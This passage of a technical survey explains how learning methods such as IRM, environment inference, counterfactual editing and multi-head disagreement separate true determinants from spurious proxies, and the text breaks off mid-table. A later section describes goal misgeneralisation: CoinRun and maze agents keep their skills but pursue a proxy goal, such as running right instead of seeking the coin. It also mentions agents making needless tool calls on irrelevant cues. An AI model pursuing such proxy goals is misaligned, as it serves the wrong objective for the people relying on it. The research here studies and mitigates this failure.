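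The constraint works here only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss counted only wrong answers, predicting the label the ink suggests would be the best use of the ink in both environments, so the constraint would not rule the ink out.

The constraint is also hard to enforce exactly, because every change to $\Phi$ changes the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty in practice:

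$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's output. If scaling the output up or down slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the output's magnitude is too small or too large there, and the penalty grows.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear regression, where the label is a number, IRM produces a model with bounded error in every environment, however much the distributions of the features change. For inputs of $d$ numbers, the proof requires more than $2d$ training environments that differ enough in a technical sense.

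### Perfect rules that still use the proxy

Classification is harder. In the example with two binary features, A always equals the label, and B agrees with the label at a rate $p$ that varies by environment. A forecast from B alone is right with probability $p$, so its accuracy varies by environment and it fails the test, which identifies B as a proxy. But B adds nothing once A is known, so a model that uses both features makes the same forecasts in every environment and passes.

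Ahuja and colleagues consider rules that answer 1 when

$$w_A A + w_B B > \tfrac{1}{2}(w_A + w_B).$$

Every such rule with $w_A > |w_B|$ is right on all four possible inputs. Take $w_A = 1$ and $w_B = 0.9$, which is heavy use of the proxy. The threshold is 0.95. The two inputs with label 0 score 0 and 0.9, and the two with label 1 score 1 and 1.9. The rule makes no errors in any environment, so no other classifier can beat it, and it satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss counts wrong answers. More environments would contain the same four inputs in different proportions, so they could not exclude this rule.

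The rule, like the model with leftover weight on B after gradient descent, can fail only if B takes new values after deployment. If B is the brightness of some ink and a new printer doubles it, an input with A = 0 and B = 2 scores 1.8, and the rule wrongly outputs 1. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classification. They assume that the determinant's values for the two classes are separated by a gap, and that its values in new environments stay within the range seen in training. If every combination of determinant and proxy values also stays within the range seen in training, ERM and IRM both succeed. If the proxy can take new values, both fail, although adding an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the model keeps, can help.

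They also prove that no method can guarantee success if the determinant itself may take new values. Suppose leg length determines whether a bird is a water bird, and in training every land bird has legs under 10 cm and every water bird has legs over 15 cm. Cut-offs at 11 cm and 14 cm fit the data equally well in every training environment, but a new environment may contain birds with 12 cm legs, which the two cut-offs classify differently.

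The theorem covers labels that depend on which side of a flat boundary the determinant's values lie, apart from a share $q$ of random errors. If those values are bounded in training and leave a gap between the classes, then every deterministic algorithm has an error above $q$ in some environment. The proxy does not cause this failure. Regression avoids the problem because its labels are numbers, so an algorithm can learn how steeply the label rises with the determinant over a narrow range and apply that slope to a wider one.

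### Stable proxies and unstable determinants

With only one environment, every representation passes IRM's test, because there is no other environment in which a different classifier could be best. IRM is then the same as ERM. Several environments do not help if the proxy behaves the same way in all of them. If the ink colour in coloured MNIST had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have looked as stable as the digit and predicted the label better, even with unlimited images.

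Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, call the missing condition *variation sufficiency*. Each proxy's relation to the label must differ between at least two training environments while the determinant's relation to the label stays the same. The condition is probably most likely to fail for proxies that would accompany the label even in a perfectly representative sample, such as water in the background of water bird photos.

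A feature can also be stable across sources without being a proper basis for prediction. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) points to variables downstream of the outcome, such as later readouts in a biological system. Final diagnostic codes, for example, may reflect a patient's death in much the same way at every hospital. They would then pass a test for stability but be useless for forecasting death on the patient's first day.

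The test can also reject a feature that does determine the label, because it relies on labellers everywhere applying the same standard. If radiologists at one hospital call faint shadows pneumonia and those at another do not, the relation between shadow and label varies, and the shadows fail the test.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses variation between environments to compare two explanations for each input variable. In one, the variable helps to produce the label, with a single coefficient shared by all environments. In the other, it follows from the label, with a separate coefficient for each environment. The method penalises separate coefficients because they make the explanation more complicated. If the prior odds are even and the prior allows each coefficient a standard deviation of 10 in standardised units, this penalty favours the shared coefficient by a factor of about 10 with two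 environments and about 10,000 with five. The data must outweigh that penalty to support separate coefficients. The conditions for identifying the right set of variables again require the environments to differ. Leaving out part of the determinant, or including a proxy, must change the label's relation to the chosen variables in at least one environment.

### Pooled data with no record of the source

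Many datasets mix several sources without recording which source each example came from. Chen and colleagues show that this can make a feature that determines the label impossible to distinguish from one that only accompanies it. They consider graphs, such as molecules, that contain one subgraph of each kind. Suppose the subgraph that determines the label disagrees with it in 20% of cases in every environment, while the other disagrees in 10% of cases in one environment and 30% in another. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can easily tell the subgraphs apart. In an equal mixture of the two environments, however, both subgraphs disagree with the label in 20% of cases. Swapping their roles would produce the same data, so any method that succeeds on one version fails on the other.

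This can happen even when one feature is more reliable than the other. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe two ways a simplified, pooled coloured MNIST could have arisen.

| What determines the label | Environment | Shape matches label | Ink matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Ink | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Ink | 2 | 70% | 85% |

In both accounts, shape matches the label in 75% of an equal mixture and ink matches it in 85%. The mismatches are independent, so both features match in 63.75% of cases, only the ink in 21.25%, only the shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for any pooled distribution of the kind they consider, because another process, in which a different feature determines the label, yields the same distribution.

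They then built both datasets and trained networks on them. One of the methods they tried, EIIL, does not require source labels. It trains an ordinary network, uses that network to guess how the data divide into environments, and then looks for features that are stable across the guessed environments. The table shows accuracy in a test environment where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time.

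| Training | Shape determines the label | Ink determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, guessing the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the determinant alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL works if the ordinary network relies on the proxy. When ink determined the label, the ordinary network relied on ink, and EIIL used the shape. IRM came close to the best achievable accuracy in both cases because it was given the source of each image, information that pooling removes.

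Chen and colleagues try to get around this with an assumption they call *variation consistency*. It states that the determinant and the proxy never have equally strong links to the label, so mixing the environments preserves which of them is stronger. This excludes the swapped subgraphs, and they think it is realistic for molecules, where the way people collect data makes such reversals unlikely. The assumption alone cannot resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, though they write that it does. Ink is the stronger predictor in all four rows of the table of accounts, so both accounts satisfy the assumption and still produce the same data. Telling them apart also requires an assumption about which feature an ordinary model will pick up, and their method does depend on an assistant model that is prone to using the proxy.

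Artificial environments can reinforce a method's mistake. Some methods cut out the subgraph that they take to be the determinant, attach it to the remainder of another graph and keep the label of the graph it came from. Suppose that the true determinant disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the proxy 15% of the time, and that the method has mistaken the proxy for the determinant. In the new graphs, the proxy still disagrees with the label only 15% of the time, but the true determinant disagrees half the time and so no longer helps predict the label.

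Lin and colleagues suggest using records that accompany the data, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the examples into environments. The record must add no information about the label once the determinant is known, and for every proxy, some division based on the record must make the proxy's relation to the label vary across environments. The label itself, or anything that causes it or results from it, is therefore a bad choice of record.

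Lin and colleagues tried this on satellite data, training a model to recognise types of land cover outside Africa and testing it in Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy. Dividing the data by location raised this to 66.1%, but dividing it by climate raised it to only 62.5%, which they attribute to climate being informative about land cover. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the proxy, accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6% when one annotation was used to divide the data, the same as for ERM, and 67.3% when seven were used. None of the seven was gender. IRM, which was given gender, reached 75.0%.

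### How much the sources have to differ

Even if someone has recorded the sources, they may differ too little to be useful. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data it takes to find the determinant, depending on how much the environments differ. Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers. A $k$-dimensional part of it determines the label $Y$, apart from noise, and the other $d-k$ dimensions are proxies that follow the label:

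$$X_j^{(e)} = \mu_j^{(e)}\, Y + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $\mu_j^{(e)}$ says how strongly proxy $j$ follows the label in environment $e$. Zhou and colleagues define a *separation parameter* $\gamma$, based on how much the average value of a proxy, given the determinant, varies between environments. In this model, it comes down to the largest difference in slope:

$$\gamma = \max_j \Big( \max_e \mu_j^{(e)} - \min_e \mu_j^{(e)} \Big).$$

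If one proxy's slope is 0.9 at one hospital and 0.5 at another, and no other proxy's slope varies more, $\gamma$ is 0.4. If $\gamma$ is zero, all environments have the same distribution, and no amount of data can identify the feature that determines the label.

Otherwise, there is a critical number of examples per environment,

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $k(d-k)$ is how many numbers it takes to specify a $k$-dimensional part of a $d$-dimensional space. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice $n^*$, some method has an average squared error of at most a constant times $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$, which falls steadily as the number $n$ of examples per environment grows. The constant $C_0$ depends on the noise and other details,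 so the formula is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting an exact number.

The table does this for inputs with ten dimensions, two of which determine the label, so $k(d-k) = 16$. It gives the amounts of data as multiples of $C_0$.

| Environments | $\gamma$ | Critical examples per environment | Critical examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 100 |
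| 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 400 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 400 |

Halving the separation $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed, because the evidence that each example provides for one candidate determinant over another grows with the square of $\gamma$. Similarly, detecting a biased coin takes four times as many tosses when the bias is half as large. The total amount of data needed depends on $\gamma$ and not on the number of environments, so a few diverse environments require less data than many similar ones. For example, ten environments with $\gamma = 0.4$ need a quarter of the data that forty environments with $\gamma = 0.2$ need.

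A few environments may not be enough, though. Suppose there are two proxies and two environments, and the proxies' slopes are 0.9 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 0.1 in the second. Both slopes change a lot, but subtracting the second proxy from the first gives a feature with a slope of 0.4 in both environments, so it looks as stable as the determinant. A third environment with slopes of 0.9 and 0.1 would show that it isn't, because its slope there is 0.8. In general, each added environment can reveal at most one new direction in which the proxies vary, so the theorem requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, or nine for the inputs in the table. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can suffice if the variation has some simpler structure.

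Their simulations seem to be such a case. They used 20 features, 4 of which determined the label, and four environments, while the theorem would require 17. However, the methods chose among the 20 features and did not have to consider every combination of them. When $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of the four selected features that determined the label rose from 20%, the rate for random picking, to 100%.

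The evidence from photographs is weaker. In what Zhou and colleagues call the high-diversity setting, IRM's accuracy on the worst group was 8 percentage points higher on CelebA and 12 points higher on the pictures of land birds and water birds. But they produced that setting by removing most of the correlation between proxy and label, and ERM improved even more, by 13 and 16 points. The weaker correlation alone could explain all of these gains.

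### Estimating the diversity of a dataset

Nobody knows the slopes in a real dataset, so Zhou and colleagues propose a substitute that anyone with source labels can calculate. Train an ordinary network, and record the values of its last layer of features for the examples from each environment. For each feature $j$, compute its correlation $\hat\rho_j^{(e)}$ with the label separately in every environment, and take the difference between the highest and the lowest. The estimate is the median of these differences:

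$$\hat\gamma = \operatorname{median}_j \Big( \max_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)} - \min_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)} \Big).$$

For example, a feature with correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in three hospitals contributes 0.5, the difference between the highest and lowest correlations. The estimate was between 0.12 and 0.22 in the researchers' low-diversity settings and between 0.38 and 0.45 in their high-diversity settings. If the estimate is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied sources before collecting more from similar ones. If it is large but the dataset is small compared with the critical size, more examples from the same sources should help.

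The estimate can mislead because $\gamma$ is set by the proxy that varies most, while the estimate is a median. If most features are stable, a strongly varying proxy has little effect on it. For example, differences of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.60 give an estimate of 0.05, even though two of the features vary a great deal. It therefore helps to look at the whole list, since the features with the largest differences are the likely proxies.

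Small samples cause the opposite error. With 100 examples per environment, a true correlation of zero typically comes out about 0.1 too high or too low. The estimate would then be about 0.1 for two identical environments and over 0.2 for five, which is as large as the values in the low-diversity settings. Shuffling the examples among the environments and repeating the calculation shows how much of the estimate is noise.

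### A possible barrier for efficient algorithms

The determinant can be impractical to find even when the data contain enough information to identify it. One method is to test every possible set of features. Choosing 4 features out of 20 gives 4,845 sets to test, but choosing 10 out of 100 gives about 17 trillion. In the simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best computationally efficient method to reach the same accuracy.

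Zhou and colleagues argue that in some cases this gap is unavoidable. In their starting problem, the label depends on the input only through one hidden combination of a few features. They assume that no algorithm can find that combination in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They then add to every input a single proxy, which follows the label more closely in one environment than in another. An exhaustive search can find the determinant with a moderate number of examples, even with just two environments, but any polynomial-time method that found it would also solve the problem they assumed to be hard. The difficulty is in finding the determinant, since the proxy is easy to spot from its varying covariance with the label.

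The result therefore depends on the assumption. The *planted clique* problem motivates this assumption. In that problem, an algorithm must find a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other, in a random graph where any other two nodes are connected with probability one half. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from the hardness of planted clique. They also show that a simple version of their own problem is easy, in which the hidden combination is visible in the plain covariances between the features and the label and can be found by computing them.

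AI systems have overturned some well-known hardness assumptions in 2026, which raises the question of whether this one still looks plausible. In October, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Zhou and colleagues do not rely on that hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many results based on it still hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker hypothesis, because the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential.

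There has been progress on planted clique too, but only for large groups. In a graph with a million nodes, the largest group that arises by chance has about 40 members, so an exhaustive search could recognise a hidden group of 100. The known efficient algorithms need a group whose size is proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, which is 1,000 here. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lowered the size that a fast algorithm can handle from about 0.61 to about 0.33 times the square root. Slower algorithms can handle even smaller groups, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for groups that become vanishingly small compared with the square root, which is the case Zhou and colleagues cite. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*,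 based an encryption scheme partly on the difficulty of that case. None of these results tests the assumption that Zhou and colleagues make, which could be false even if planted clique is hard.

They describe the barrier as a worst case and do not expect it in typical datasets. They think efficient methods work when the shortcuts' correlations with the label visibly vary between environments and the determining feature's correlation does not, and that coloured MNIST, CelebA and the bird pictures roughly satisfy this condition. For an unfamiliar dataset, they suggest holding the data fixed and comparing a search that uses little computation with searches that use more. If accuracy keeps rising with more computation, the problem behaves like a hard one, and a failure of IRM or a similar method is then weak evidence that the data contain no stable feature.

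## Testing a feature by changing it

Someone who can edit inputs can test a feature without needing sources that differ in the right way. They can change that feature and leave the rest of the input alone. If the trained network's output changes, the network uses the feature, and if the correct label changes, the label depends on it. A program can check the output, but checking the label takes a person who knows the task or a measurement of the real outcome.

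It is easy to confuse a feature's effect on the network's answer with its effect on the correct label. If a network trained on red 3s and green 7s has learned to rely on colour, recolouring a 3 green changes its answer, but the correct label changes only if the task is to name the colour.

| | Correct label changes | Correct label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's output changes** | The model uses a feature that the task uses, though perhaps in the wrong way | The model relies on a proxy and will fail where the proxy and the label come apart |
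| **Model's output stays the same** | The model is missing part of the determinant | The model rightly ignores the feature |

If the task is to name the digit, the colour network has two of these faults. Its answer changes when someone recolours a 3 but not when someone replaces a red 3 with a red 7. The remedy depends on the cell. Training a model to ignore a feature makes sense in the upper right cell, but in the upper left cell it would make the model worse at the task.

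A single edit may not be enough. In the example with two binary features, four rules fit the training data perfectly when A and B always agree. Suppose we take one input where both features are 1 and another where both are 0, and flip B in each.

| Rule the network learned | Both 1, then B becomes 0 | Both 0, then B becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Stays 1 | Stays 0 |
| Answer B | Changes to 0 | Changes to 1 |
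| Answer 1 if both are 1 | Changes to 0 | Stays 0 |
| Answer 1 if either is 1 | Stays 1 | Changes to 1 |

Both edits are needed to identify the rule, because either one alone leaves two candidates. The edited inputs are the conflicting examples that the training data lacked. A person then labels the same two inputs to settle which rule is right.

The choice of which output to compare also matters. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the test to AI agents that choose between tools, such as a web search, before they answer a question. Each question comes in two versions, with and without an irrelevant cue. An agent may run a needless search because of the cue, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Comparing only the final answers would miss this shortcut, so the comparison has to include the choice of tool.

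### Necessity and sufficiency

The effect of a feature on the correct label can itself be a matter of degree. Joshi, Pan and He measure it with two probabilities in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{X_i \neq x_i} \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big).$$

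Here $X_i$ is the feature, $X_{-i}$ is the rest of the input, and $Y_{X_i \neq x_i}$ is the label that the example would have if the feature took some other value. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label $y$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{X_i = x_i} = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y \neq y\big).$$

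If a review calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, replacing his name with another director's would leave the review favourable, so the name is unnecessary. Adding his name to an unfavourable review wouldn't make it favourable, so the name is also insufficient. In contrast, the sentence "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier statement that the differential compounds over time. Nobody can tell whether the two sentences contradict each other without knowing whether "not" is there, so the word is necessary. It is still insufficient, because many sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing.

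This causal sufficiency differs from statistical sufficiency, which means that once the feature is known, the rest of the input gives no more information about the label. In the collection of red 3s and green 7s, colour is statistically sufficient even when the task is to name the digit. But for that task, colour's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both zero, because recolouring a digit never changes which digit it is.

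Both probabilities depend on the rest of the input. If one sentence describes a happy woman and the next has her angrily saying that something "will not work", the sentences still conflict without "not", because she is happy in one and angry in the other. The title "Titanic" usually doesn't affect whether a review is favourable, but it does in a review that says another film is as good as *Titanic*. Joshi and colleagues therefore average over many examples to get one figure for each feature.

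One way to estimate a feature's necessity is to hide it and have a language model fill the gap with something else that fits. People then label the altered example, and the share of labels that change is the estimate. People must do the labeling because the answers of the model under test would show only which features that model uses.

They tried this on 20 randomly chosen examples, which they labelled themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap (the share of words that two sentences have in common) and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added as an artificial proxy. With so few examples, the first two figures could each be off by about 0.2, so they don't show that negation matters more than overlap, but both are clearly above zero.

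The estimate also depends on the replacement words. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" makes the inference invalid, but replacing "The actor" with "An actor" doesn't. A language model that generated mostly near-synonyms would make word overlap look less necessary than one that generated unrelated words.

### Why reversing a feature is only half a test

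Reversing or replacing an irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, is a complete test, because a good model's output should stay the same. Changing a necessary feature should change a good model's output, but it will also change the output of a model that uses only that feature. An example is a crude rule, applied to four short verdicts, that outputs "negative" whenever a verdict contains "not".

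| Verdict | Correct label | Crude rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| good | Positive | Positive |
| not good | Negative | Negative |
| bad | Negative | Positive |
| not bad | Positive | Negative |

Adding or removing "not" always changes both the correct label and the crude rule's answer, so someone who records only whether the answer changes cannot tell the rule from a competent reader. Replacing "good" with "bad" while keeping "not" distinguishes them, because it changes the correct label but not the rule's answer.

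Testing whether a model treats a feature as sufficient means holding the feature fixed and changing the rest of the input until the correct label changes. The formal definition of sufficiency is slightly too loose. It covers adding "not" only to verdicts that aren't already negative, and the only such verdict without "not" is "good". Adding "not" makes it negative, so "not" gets a probability of sufficiency of 1, even though "not bad" is positive. It is safer to try the feature in contexts of every label.

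Changing the rest of the input also brings in other features that the model may not have learned to handle. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained two language models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, and tested whether the models treated high word overlap as proof that the second sentence follows from the first. They used two test sets: HANS, a challenge set in which all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, and ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words do. The table shows the models' accuracy.

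| Model | HANS, follows | HANS, does not follow | MNLI pairs, follows | MNLI pairs, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On the pairs that should expose the shortcut, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in HANS and 93.6% in the MNLI set. A developer with only HANS would conclude that the model relies heavily on word overlap, while one with only the MNLI pairs would conclude that it hardly does. When a HANS hypothesis doesn't follow from its premise, the reason is often the passive voice or a word such as "probably". These are rare in MNLI, so some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar.

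Testing the same grammar in pairs that share few words could separate the two explanations. If the model also fails on those pairs, grammar is at least part of the problem. If it fails only when the overlap is high, the shortcut is the better explanation. The MNLI figure still applies to text that resembles MNLI, so which test set matters more depends on the text the system will receive.

### Training two models to disagree

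To edit a feature, someone has to think of it first. When several unknown features might explain the labels, a developer can train models that fit the same data in different ways and find out where they disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a network that has one shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels. The heads also receive unlabelled inputs from the conditions where the system will run, and training pushes their predictions on those inputs apart. The objective is

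$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I\big(f_i(X_T);\, f_j(X_T)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is each head's loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled inputs $X_T$. The third keeps how often a head gives each answer close to an expected frequency $p(y)$, so that no head can lower the second term by giving every unlabelled input the same answer. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms.

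Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information rather than reward plain disagreement. A head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer on the unlabelled inputs would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. In the example with two binary features, suppose A and B always agree in the labelled data and are independent in the unlabelled data. The rules "answer A" and "answer B" then share no information, while every other pair chosen from the four perfect rules shares at least 0.12 bits, so the objective favours the pair that separates the determinant from the proxy.

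The disagreement between the heads doesn't show which of the two features is the determinant, so someone has to label a few inputs. The method ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, selects the top ones for labelling, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right about each input they disagree on, so a single reliable label is enough to choose between them. If one label in ten is wrong at random and one head follows the determinant, a majority of five labels picks the wrong head less than 1% of the time.

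Labels on randomly chosen inputs are less efficient. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. For two heads and 95% confidence, this gives 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points and 877 if they differ by 10.

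They tested the method on Shah and colleagues' collages of a digit and a vehicle, labelled by vehicle. When the vehicle was independent of the digit, accuracy was over 75% with two heads and at chance with ordinary training. One label was enough to choose the better head. They also removed every land bird on water and every water bird on land from a training set of bird pictures. They then gave the heads unlabelled pictures of all four kinds and used 16 labels to choose between the heads. Accuracy in the worst group was 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 47.1% for the better of two methods designed for imperfect correlations. Two independently trained networks reached only 34.8%, probably because both preferred the easier feature.

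The gains were uneven on data with more natural correlations. On images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital that supplied no labelled data, the method reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. On chest X-rays, where a drain used to treat a collapsed lung is a proxy for the condition, the AUROC among patients without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. On the standard version of CelebA, the method's worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method tuned with group labels. Without group labels for tuning, the other method reached 40.6%.

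The method fails if the proxy and the determinant never appear without each other in the unlabelled data. A rule based on either one then gives the same answers on the new inputs, so the heads cannot differ in the relevant way. Photographs of cows from more pastures would not help, but a few dozen unlabelled photographs from beaches might. The heads also won't learn different rules if only one rule fits the labelled data, but in that case there is no ambiguity to resolve.

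The number of heads matters too. In collages of four pictures, each of which predicted the label, two heads could not represent all four features. With four heads, accuracy on the hardest picture was still only 53.4%, where chance was 50%. A developer who sees two heads that rely on different proxies might pick the better one and miss the feature that determines the label.

### The coin at the end of the level

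The same tie can occur in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

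When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain the term.

Moving the coin showed that the agent did not pursue it, but left open whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates did not visibly change with whether the coin was present. The two parts had learned different proxies, so testing one would not have revealed which proxy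 the other used.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it has learned to seek the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way, and it reached 59.13% of randomly placed coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right reached 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles could explain the entire small difference.

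They then resolved the tie much as Lee and colleagues do. Their method compared the rewarded training levels with 50 unrewarded levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two reached 65.42% of the coins. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each candidate, and after further training on the chosen reward the agent reached 71.70%. The algorithm that found the candidates is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well it would work elsewhere.

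An agent may also fail to represent the determining feature at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when passing the coin. They then trained a separate program on levels with moved coins to decide when to ask. Working from the screen image, this program asked 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never without it. Working from the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. The agent's features probably do not represent the coin, in which case adding a new output layer to them could not recover the intended goal.

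Including a few training levels that separate the coin from the end of the level can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could reach coins anywhere in the level.

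The share of conflicting examples needed varies between tasks, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were conflicting, while in the third about 1% was enough to prevent this. When 1% of levels conflict, an agent that fails all of them loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it.

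Their remedy is to select levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the usual corner has no regret when the prize is there and high regret when it isn't, so selecting high-regret levels finds the conflicting ones without anyone having to identify the proxy. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were conflicting. Their main limits were that they could not select conflicting levels that never arose and that they needed a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the most complicated game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, a poor estimate made one of the methods do worse than ordinary training.

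It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Some agents trained on one object and then on another, and they still valued features of the first object that were irrelevant in the second stage. Someone who knows only the last stage of an agent's training may therefore not think to test the feature that guides its behaviour.

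### Letting the agent look for the exception

An agent can look for conflicting examples instead of waiting for them. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise. More mornings in the same place will only strengthen the correlation, but moving out of earshot will break it.

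Their system keeps a model of which variables in its environment influence which others. To test a suspected positive influence of one variable on another, it rewards an agent for maximizing the first while minimizing the second. It then adds the agent's new experience to the data, refits the model and looks for the next doubtful link. In a small grid world with keys, chests and a lamp, this gave more accurate models than data from random actions or from an agent pursuing the game's ordinary reward.

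Random actions are enough in principle if some model predicts everything perfectly, because they eventually produce every situation. They can fail when predictions are noisy and the revealing situation is hard to reach. If reaching it takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, random behaviour gets there about once in a million attempts, so the data barely penalise the shortcut. Volodin and colleagues therefore look for the model with the smallest loss under the worst possible behaviour of the agent:

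$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G),$$

where $L_\pi(G)$ is the prediction error of model $G$ on data that an agent with behaviour $\pi$ collects. This favours a noisy feature that works everywhere over a precise one that works only along the usual route. The variables themselves came from a function that the researchers wrote by hand, so the agent could test only the links between features that they had already thought to include.

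## Choosing a training method to suit the determinant

After using edits or several data sources to identify the feature that determines the label, a developer still has to train a model that uses it. The right method depends on whether this determinant is fully informative, meaning the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once the determinant is known, or only partially informative.

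Ahuja and colleagues compared methods on both versions of coloured MNIST. In the original version, some labels are flipped at random and the ink colour follows the resulting labels, so the digit only partly predicts the label. In the other version, the digit determines the label. For this version, they gave each of the ten digits its own colour, used that colour for every image in one training environment and for about nine in ten in the other, and coloured the test images at random. They tried two additions to ordinary training, the constraint from invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much of the input the model keeps. The table shows test accuracy.

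| Training method | Digit partially informative | Digit fully informative |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8% | 60.3% |
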